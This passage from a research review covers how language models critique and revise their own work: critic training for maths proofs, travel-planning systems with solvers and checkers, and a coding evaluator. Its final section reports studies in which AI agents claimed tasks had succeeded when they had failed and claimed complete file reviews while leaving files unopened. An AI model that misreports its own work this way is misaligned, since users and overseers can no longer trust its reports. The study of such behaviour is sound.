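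| Qwen3-4B (2026), average of five maths tests | First answers | After revision | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 56.0% | 64.1% | 8.1 points |
| Trained only on solving | 62.2% | 67.4% | 5.2 |
| ThinkTwice | 65.6% | 71.9% | 6.3 |

These scores estimate the chance that at least one of four answers is right, so they are higher than the accuracy a user would see from a single answer. ThinkTwice had the best scores both before and after revision, but revision helped it less than it helped the untrained model, which had more mistakes left to fix.

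On the training problems, the rate at which ThinkTwice changed right answers to wrong ones fell almost to zero in the second half of training. Jiao and colleagues also had each trained model revise the others' solutions, and ThinkTwice did best whichever model had written them. Some of its repairs completed an unfinished solution, so not every gain means the model found a mistake, as was also true in the experiments on answer format.

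Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained models to revise while still writing. In their method, PASR, another language model scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A response that includes revisions gains one point if it scores clearly above the average of several responses without revisions, and loses one point if it scores clearly below. If the scores are about the same, it loses half a point, which discourages needless changes.

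Across ten varied tests, Qwen3-8B on average gained 8.2 points and wrote 41.6% fewer tokens. The gains behind such an average can be uneven. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained 29 points on MMLU and 18 on a summarisation test, but an average of only 1.4 on the other eight.

Two groups reran SCoRe on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and got opposite results. The MATH score fell from 68.4% to 63.2% in Han and colleagues' experiment and rose from 76.0% to 81.5% in Jiang and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues had to write their own version of SCoRe because the original code isn't public, so implementation details may matter a great deal.

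### Training a critic and a writer together

A mathematical proof can't be checked against an answer key, and even a correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a proof critic and used it to train the proof writer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the system from one of its own language models.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had a model write candidate solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The critic had to list a proof's faults and predict this score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

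A critic can still earn this reward if it predicts the right score for a flawed proof but invents the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the critiques as well, and used those scores to train a second critic, the "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the first critic could lose its reward for inventing faults even if its score was right.

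The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before. The ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

The proof-writing model also needed training to assess its own proofs. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to mark the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Khullar and colleagues later found similar leniency in models rating their own patches.

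The researchers responded by basing 76% of the writer's reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. The table shows the rewards for four cases, all with the correct format. Where the score is accurate, it also assumes that the assessment is fully justified.

| Actual proof | Writer's assessment | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
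| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The model writing the proof always gets more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but it gets far more than either for a correct proof. It therefore does best by finding and fixing its faults before it finishes.

As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder for the critic to find, so the critic needed new training examples. At first, people labelled these examples with the help of several critiques per proof. Shao and colleagues later automated the labelling by having the model write many critiques of each proof and many assessments of each critique that reported a fault. A proof received a low score if enough critiques agreed on that score and most assessments confirmed the faults those critiques reported. It received full marks if no reported fault was confirmed. In the last two rounds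 of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

The final model can write, criticise and revise by itself. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs scored higher as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight. However, the researchers graded these proofs with their own critic, and they had trained the writer to get high scores from it.

The contest results are stronger evidence because human experts graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

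To get these results, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. For every fully solved problem, a proof passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its proofs. Shao and colleagues don't report running the same search without critiques in the revision prompts, so the contest results don't show how much the critiques improved the proofs and how much they only helped to select good ones.

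### Rechecking inside reasoning models

The checking that reasoning models do before they reply looks like a self-feedback loop inside a single response. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, and had another model mark each place where an answer appeared. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with 94% of the marks.

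More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where errors are more common.

Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from examples of rechecking. They cut long solutions at different points, from the first to the sixth appearance of the right answer, and fine-tuned two smaller models on equal amounts of text from each version. Training on the versions with the most rechecking raised accuracy by about 4 points more than training on those with the least. Nearly all of the difference came from better first answers, with only 0.3 points from later corrections. The researchers suspect that the longer solutions help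 because they show several routes to the same answer.

The study counts only rechecks that come after a complete answer and leaves out slips that a model corrects halfway through a calculation, so reasoning models may correct themselves more often than these figures suggest. The share of corrections is also low partly because the first answers were good. Tsui's reasoning models had to continue directly from planted errors, and they repaired most of them.

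The findings suggest that just asking a reasoning model to recheck its answer will add little, because the model has probably already checked and confirmed it. Jiao and colleagues found that a leading model's score on a set of competition problems fell slightly after such a request. A second pass is more useful if something changes, for instance if the critic works in a new conversation or follows a procedure that the first pass didn't use.

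All of this evidence comes from maths problems with a single answer. Models might correct plans at a different rate, because a plan contains many details that a model could recheck separately. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) also reports systematic failures in models' reflection on an open-ended task, where they had to produce four items in each session.

### Whether the skill would transfer to plans

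An itinerary has no single right answer to use as PAG's answer key or as the reference for PASR's judge. Training could instead reward a critic for verdicts that match those of a program such as VAL or TravelPlanner's rule checker.

If such a program exists, though, a planner can call it directly, and a trained critic would add little. A critic would be most valuable for constraints that nobody has coded, such as whether a day leaves enough time to rest, so its skill would have to transfer to these from the constraints it trained on.

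The evidence for transfer comes mostly from closely related tasks. SCoRe's model trained on one set of short Python programs and improved on another. PAG's critic, trained on its own maths answers, raised its score from 37.8 to 86.6 on a separate test of judging maths solutions. But in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of models trained to score answers, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that many of these models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They also report that models that reason better tend to judge better, especially in maths and code, so critics may improve without special training.

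Even if PAG's critic were as accurate on itineraries as on MATH, a larger share of its approvals would be wrong because fewer plans are valid. About 94% of its approvals would be right on MATH, but only 27% on itineraries from Chen and colleagues' best fine-tuned planner.

Skill at revision may not transfer easily either. The travel-planning agent in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* learned to correct local errors but failed to rebuild a trip around a different city. SCoRe, PAG, ThinkTwice, PASR and DeepSeekMath-V2 were not tested on itineraries.

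DeepSeekMath-V2's approach seems the easiest to adapt, because it needs expert scores rather than a correct answer for every problem. Travel agents could score plans and critiques as the mathematicians scored proofs. The meta-verifier would also address the baseless complaints that Chen and colleagues saw. Complaints about an itinerary are often easy to check. If a critic objects that Guesthouse Auer requires three nights, a second critic can check this by looking up one entry.

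Missed violations are harder to deal with once people stop labelling the plans, because there is no complaint about the violation to check. If every critique missed the same violation, the automatic procedure would give the faulty plan the highest score and train the next critic to approve it.

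## Built systems and what their makers report

Builders of planning systems seldom rely only on a model to judge its own plan. Some check the plan with a program, some check it with a separate model call, and some accept the agent's own report that it has finished. Published final pass rates on TravelPlanner range from under 20% to over 98%. Much of that spread depends on how many of the benchmark's rules the designers built into their system, so a score means little without that information.

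### Coded critics around a language model

LLM-Modulo is the design from Kambhampati and colleagues in which outside critics judge a model's candidate plans. With VAL as the critic, it solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, then adapted it to TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, with all the necessary information in the prompt. The procedure has four steps:

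1. The model writes a plan.
2. The model converts the plan into a structured form that programs can read.
3. Coded critics check it, each for one constraint, such as the budget or the variety of attractions.
4. The critics' complaints go into a new prompt, and the model tries again until no critic objects or the rounds run out.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* uses critics drawn from the benchmark's own hard and commonsense constraints, so oracle feedback is part of the system itself. It reports gains of 15.56% for GPT-4o and 20.56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ten rounds of feedback. These appear to be percentage points, because they correspond to exactly 28 and 37 of the 180 requests.

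LLM-Modulo gained more plans than the 12 that oracle feedback added in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This may be because its critics also checked the hard constraints, it ran for more rounds, or it used newer models.

A rejection from LLM-Modulo is also useful to the traveller, who learns that the plan failed and which constraint it broke.

### Handing the search to a solver

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the language model for less of the work. GPT-4 translated the request into constraints written as code, and the solver Z3 looked for a plan that satisfied them. Solvers like Z3 search for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic statements all true, and can also prove that no such values exist.

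For the Salzburg trip, the unknowns would include the hotel for each night and the restaurant for each meal. The statements would require a total price of at most €400, stays that meet each hotel's minimum number of nights, a different restaurant for each meal, and no flights. GPT-4 would write these statements but would not have to add up the prices.

Hao and colleagues based the instructions and sample code in GPT-4's prompt on three requests from TravelPlanner's training set, and tuned the prompt on the rest. They limited the solver to 30 minutes per request, because there are very many combinations and some requests have very few valid plans.

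Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLAS*, a paper about a rival system, that the method reached 93.9% with GPT-4. They object that this score depends on knowing all the benchmark's constraints and scoring rules beforehand, which a real travel assistant would not. The objection fairly limits what the score means, but the result is still striking because GPT-4-Turbo passed only 4.4% of requests when it wrote the plans itself. Once someone has written down the rules, a 2024 model can plan trips well by leaving both the search and the checking to a program.

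### Searching with a coded evaluator

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a system without a solver. The language model writes a set of candidate plans, a program scores them, and the model recombines and refines candidates over several generations. One draft for Salzburg might have an affordable hotel but repeat a restaurant, while another has varied restaurants but an expensive hotel. The model could combine the first draft's hotel with the second's meals.

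With Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mind Evolution solved more than 98% of the problems in TravelPlanner and NATURAL PLAN. Models from the same family had become less accurate on NATURAL PLAN's trip-planning problems when they corrected their own answers without help.

Lee and colleagues also compared methods using equal amounts of computation, which most of the self-feedback experiments did not do. Mind Evolution did significantly better than either sampling many plans and keeping the best or revising one plan repeatedly. Stechly and colleagues had found that plain sampling with a sound verifier often did as well as feedback, but this result is evidence that revision can improve on sampling when a program scores every draft. The comparison alone does not show how much of the advantage comes from the feedback and how much from recombining plans.

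A reliable evaluator can also save money. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a two-stage version in which a faster model handles the easier problems and a stronger one takes over the difficult ones. This works because the evaluator identifies which problems remain unsolved.

Mind Evolution doesn't need the problem in formal notation, but someone still has to code the evaluator. The search could hardly have reached 98% unless its evaluator almost always agreed with the benchmark's scoring, so in practice the system depended on the benchmark's rules as much as the solver did.

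### What the code leaves unchecked

A solver guarantees only that the plan satisfies the constraints given to the solver. If the model leaves out the minimum stay when it translates the Salzburg request, the solver could return the €355 plan with two nights at the Brunner Inn. The proof would be correct, but the traveller couldn't book the room because the inn requires a stay of three nights.

A translation can also be too strict. If the model mistakenly wrote the budget as €300, the solver might report that no plan exists, and more computing time would not help. A mistranslated constraint affects every candidate plan for that request, whereas a critic's mistake may affect only one draft.

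Such omissions are probably common enough to matter, since the two models in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* missed at least one requirement in about one request in seven. But the model's list of constraints is short. The ATLAS paper prints a list of ten for a trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, which a traveller could read in a minute. Checking the itinerary itself would mean looking up every booking.

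Code also can't check preferences that nobody has written as a rule. A solver will accept a 5 a.m. train if the constraints allow it, and a traveller who wanted a restful weekend may not think to rule it out. Designers can have a model judge whether a plan meets such preferences, but then they rely on a model critic again for the part of the plan that is hardest to verify.

### ATLAS, a checker made from a language model

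Choi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Cloud, wanted a travel planner that works without the rulebook. ATLAS receives no list of the benchmark's constraints and has to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself. It divides the work among five components, which all run on the same underlying model:

| Component | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Search Agent | Looks up transport, lodging, restaurants and attractions |
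| Constraint Manager | Lists the constraints in the request and the search results, plus unstated ones such as returning home |
| Planner | Writes a plan, taking account of earlier attempts and complaints |
| Checker | Judges the plan valid, invalid or impossible with the available information, and explains why |
| Search Advisor | Works out what information is missing when the Checker finds the task impossible, and proposes new searches |

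The Planner and Checker run as separate calls and form a self-feedback loop. In one example, the Planner had five people drive from Charlotte to Hilton Head and back. The Checker objected that the data contained no return drive, and the Planner changed the return journey to a flight. The Checker then pointed out that the travellers would leave their car behind, so the Planner switched both legs to flights and the Checker approved.

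The second complaint was a good catch, because it required comparing the first day with the last. The first complaint would have puzzled a human traveller, since people who can drive somewhere can usually drive back. The Planner accepted it, which led to the mistake with the car.

Choi and colleagues compared ATLAS with ReAct, a common design in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They then added the parts of ATLAS step by step:

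| Version (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | Valid plans out of 180 | Final pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, no checks | 32 | 17.8% |
| One check | 53 | 29.4% |
| Up to three checks | 56 | 31.1% |
| Up to five checks | 58 | 32.2% |
| Up to three checks per search, and five more searches | 80 | 44.4% |
| Full system, with two benchmark rules supplied | 107 | 59.4% |

The first check brought most of the benefit. It also raised the number of plans that met all the commonsense constraints from 47 to 76, whereas GPT-4-Turbo's criticism raised that number by only one in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This is the best sign so far that a newer model's criticism can improve itineraries.

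The 21 extra valid plans probably overstate the Checker's contribution. The paper's main text reports a 20.6% pass rate for ReAct, or 37 valid plans, which would reduce the gain to 16. ReAct also delivered no plan for eight requests. And it seems to have run without the Constraint Manager, whose removal from the full system lowered the pass rate from 44.4% to 30.0%. Testing a version with the Constraint Manager but no Checker would have shown how much the Checker contributed.

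Further checks added only five plans, a gain small enough to be due to chance. More searching did better because it brought in new information, which a critic needs to fix a trip when the only suitable hotel is missing from the search results.

The two rules in the last row forbid repeating a restaurant or combining flights with driving. Choi and colleagues consider them specific to the benchmark, and supplying them raised the pass rate by 15 points. With Claude Sonnet 4, they raised it from 23.3% to 33.3%. The Constraint Manager did much better with rules that appeared in the search results. Violations of the minimum stay, one of the constraints GPT-4-Turbo handled worst in 2024, fell from 33 to 4.

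The paper doesn't report how often the Checker wrongly approved a plan. It says the loop usually found a plan the Checker accepted before reaching its limits, but 100 of the 180 final plans broke a constraint. The Checker must therefore have approved quite a few invalid plans, including some that broke rules it had never been given.

Longer trips remained much harder. ATLAS with Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.0% of three-day requests, 31.7% of five-day ones and 26.7% of seven-day ones. It passed 35.0% of the 1,000 test requests, compared with 19.5% for ReAct.

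It was also slower, taking about 4 to 8 minutes for the median plan, 2 to 3 times as long as ReAct, and it used 9 to 14 times as many output tokens. The paper's text gives longer times, about 6 and 15 minutes. Choi and colleagues don't test whether the same Checker could have done as well by choosing among several ReAct plans, with the same time and tokens.

### The 84% result with live search

The ATLAS paper's most prominent figure is a final pass rate of 84% with live web search, reached after the experimenters had twice told the system which constraints its plan violated. The pass rate on the first attempt was 26.1%.

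| System (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | 26.1% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| ReAct | 21.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
| Single agent | 3.9% | 17.2% | 27.2% |

Choi and colleagues present the feedback as a simulated conversation with a user. But to give this feedback, a user would have to spot every violation, including an invented hotel or a repeated restaurant, so the setup is closer to oracle feedback.

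Before any outside feedback, ATLAS produced 47 valid plans and ReAct produced 38, a difference that could be due to chance. The Checker therefore added little in this setting until outside feedback had identified the faults. Choi and colleagues suggest that the many options in live search make a first valid plan easier to find, which leaves less for their system to contribute.

The revision results are more encouraging. ATLAS repaired at least 78 of its 133 faulty plans (59%) after one round, while in 2024 GPT-4-Turbo repaired 28% in its first round with an oracle. The tasks weren't equally hard, because the live version dropped the constraints on room types and house rules and offered many more replacements. Still, accurate criticism seems to help a 2025 system more than it helped the models in the first itinerary experiments.

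### HiMAP-Travel and checks during planning

In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a system should start checking a plan before it is complete, since overspending on the first day can spoil every later day. In their system, a Coordinator assigns a city and a suggested budget to each day. Separate day planners then fill in the days in parallel, while a program called the monitor tracks what the days share.

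The monitor is a program that tracks the total spent so far, the places already booked and the mode of transport. A day planner must submit its bookings to the monitor before they count. If two day planners both choose dinner at the Krone, the monitor accepts the first booking and returns an error to the second planner, which must choose again. A day planner can also report that its assignment is impossible and by how much the budget falls short, and the Coordinator then divides up the trip differently. The first division worked in 89% of cases.

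All the roles use one small model, Qwen3-8B, which Bui and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's 45 training requests. Its final pass rate on the validation requests was 52.8%. They then removed one part at a time:

| Version (Qwen3-8B, 2026) | Final pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 52.8% |
| Without renegotiation between the planners | 48.9% |
| Without parallel planning | 45.6% |
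| Without the monitor | 43.2% |
| Without the Coordinator | 39.8% |
| DeepTravel, an agent that plans the days in order, with the same model and training data | 45.6% |

Without the monitor, 34% of plans broke the rules on variety, compared with 8% with it. The system also fell slightly below DeepTravel, so dividing the trip among several planners seems to have helped only when a program tracked their shared limits. Removing the Coordinator hurt results even more, so the monitor was not solely responsible for the system's performance.

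Bui and colleagues attribute the failures of ordinary agents to "constraint drift", in which a model attends less to the budget as its context fills up. On five-day trips, DeepTravel was within budget 98% of the time on day 1 but only 42% on day 5, while HiMAP-Travel was within budget 91% of the time on day 5. This pattern fits their explanation, but the figures would fall even without drift, because spending accumulates and a trip that exceeds its budget is most likely to do so near the end.

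The monitor covers three rules. It doesn't check routes, cuisines, room types or minimum stays, which the model has to get right by itself. In its main test, ATLAS wasn't told about two of the three rules, which forbid repeating a restaurant or mixing flights with driving. HiMAP-Travel's training also used rewards based on the benchmark's constraints. Bui and colleagues report beating ATLAS by 17.65 points on the test requests, but that comparison uses the version of ATLAS without the two rules. On the validation requests, ATLAS with the rules scored 59.4%, above HiMAP-Travel's 52.8%, though ATLAS used a much more powerful model.

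The travel systems differ in so many ways that a ranking would mislead. Their reported results are easier to interpret next to the rules each one had:

| System | What checks the plan | Benchmark rules supplied | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-Modulo (GPT-4o, 2024) | Coded critics | All | 15.6 points above the model's own score |
| Hao and colleagues (GPT-4, 2024) | Solver | All | 93.9% |
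| Mind Evolution (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2025) | Coded evaluator | All, in effect | Over 98% |
| ATLAS (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | Separate call to the model | None | 44.4% |
| ATLAS with hints (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | Separate call to the model | Two | 59.4% |
| HiMAP-Travel (Qwen3-8B, 2026) | Coded monitor, for three rules | Three, plus rewards in training | 52.8% |

LLM-Modulo had as many rules as the systems near the top but gained far less, so both the rules and the way a system searches for a plan matter.

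### A tuned evaluator for long coding runs

Software is a useful comparison because an application must meet many requirements at once, and nobody can code all of them in advance. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an engineering report by Rajasekaran on getting Claude to build whole applications over several hours. The agents confidently praised their own work when asked to assess it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, which has no equivalent of a software test.

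Rajasekaran's remedy was to separate the roles. In the system for building applications, a planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the result. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, which gave it evidence that the generator's text alone couldn't provide.

Before each stage of work, the generator and evaluator agreed on what counted as finished. For one stage of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator also graded broader qualities such as functionality and code quality, and the work went back if any of these scored below the threshold.

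Separating the evaluator from the generator wasn't enough to make it strict. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then, the evaluator missed some layout problems and bugs in features that were harder to reach. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

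This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models rate their own work more generously in the conversation that produced it. But Rajasekaran's evaluator was still lenient in a fresh role, which suggests that authorship explains only part of the leniency.

The report bases its comparison on a single request for a game-making program. Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, produced one in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable and had many more features, but it cost over 20 times as much. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator. Rajasekaran also didn't compare the full system with the best of twenty attempts by the single agent, which would have cost about the same.

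In the work on web design, the instructions improved the designs even before any feedback. Both the generator and the evaluator received the grading criteria, and the first designs were already better than designs made without the criteria. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar when they moved a requirement from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one.

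A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, reduced the need for the evaluator. Rajasekaran dropped the separate stages and left evaluation until the end of the build. The evaluator became an unnecessary cost on tasks the model could already do well, but it still found serious gaps on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't record anything.

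This is a maker's account of a few runs. It gives no false acceptance or false rejection rates, and the person who judged the results had also tuned the evaluator to agree with him. The account is good evidence that an untuned critic can be too lenient to use, since the author had little reason to exaggerate that, but much weaker evidence of how accurate the tuned critic became.

### When agents report their own success

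Many agents have no critic. They stop when they judge the work finished, and their last message is the only assessment the user sees. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this message from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the actual outcomes in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed 1,730 tasks. In 616 of these (36%), the agent claimed a success that hadn't happened, such as a refund that didn't exist. In 753, the agent admitted the failure or handed the customer over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous.

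| Type of service | Tasks completed | Failures | Failures reported as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 3% |

If the agents reported every completed task as a success, about 11% of the success claims in airline service and 12% in retail were false, compared with 0.4% in telecom.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the device's state and so contradict the agent. Advani suspects this is why false reports were so rare, but cautions that more settings of this kind would be needed to establish the cause.

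Reasoning at length didn't prevent false reports. Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate. Advani also examined older agents, built on models such as GPT-4o, that worked with personal apps and recorded success or failure in a database. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures, a figure that excludes agents that stopped without recording anything.

Other models were poor at detecting the false reports. Advani gave the conversations to five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the task's full requirements. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success. A simple statistical program based on the words in the conversation scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't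 seen, but it had learned from examples with known outcomes, so someone has to check many real outcomes before such a program can be used.

Outcome checks also have faults. Anthropic describes a booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked this as a failure, although the solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

One developer found the same kind of false report on simpler tasks in a small, informal test of browser agents. The developer ran Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b 160 times on four tasks and compared each agent's report with the state of the web page. The agents failed but claimed success in 91 runs, and did not admit failure in any of the 160. Results varied greatly by task, with no failures on a simple login, and nobody else has repeated the test. When the developer cut off the session partway through a login, Mistral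 Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs, so agents may be more likely to acknowledge obvious failures than subtle ones.

These comparisons measure whether the task succeeded. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had done the work they reported. They gave 12 current models sets of files to review, such as a payment service's code or a collection of proofs, and recorded which files each agent opened. The test was generous, since reading one distinctive line counted as opening a file, and every set was small enough for the models to read in full.

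In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213. It disclosed the gap in only 152, about one in five.

| Model (2026) | Incomplete reviews | Share of these that were misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 65% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 76% |
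| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 96% |

Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reports into these categories, so some labels may be wrong. But it received the list of unopened files, so it didn't have to work out what the agent had done.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files opened, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

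When a critic of travel plans reports that every hotel's minimum stay is satisfied, it may have looked up all the hotels or only the first. A program that knows nothing about travel can determine which from the record of lookups. A separate check would still be needed to show that the critic compared the minimum with the right number of nights.
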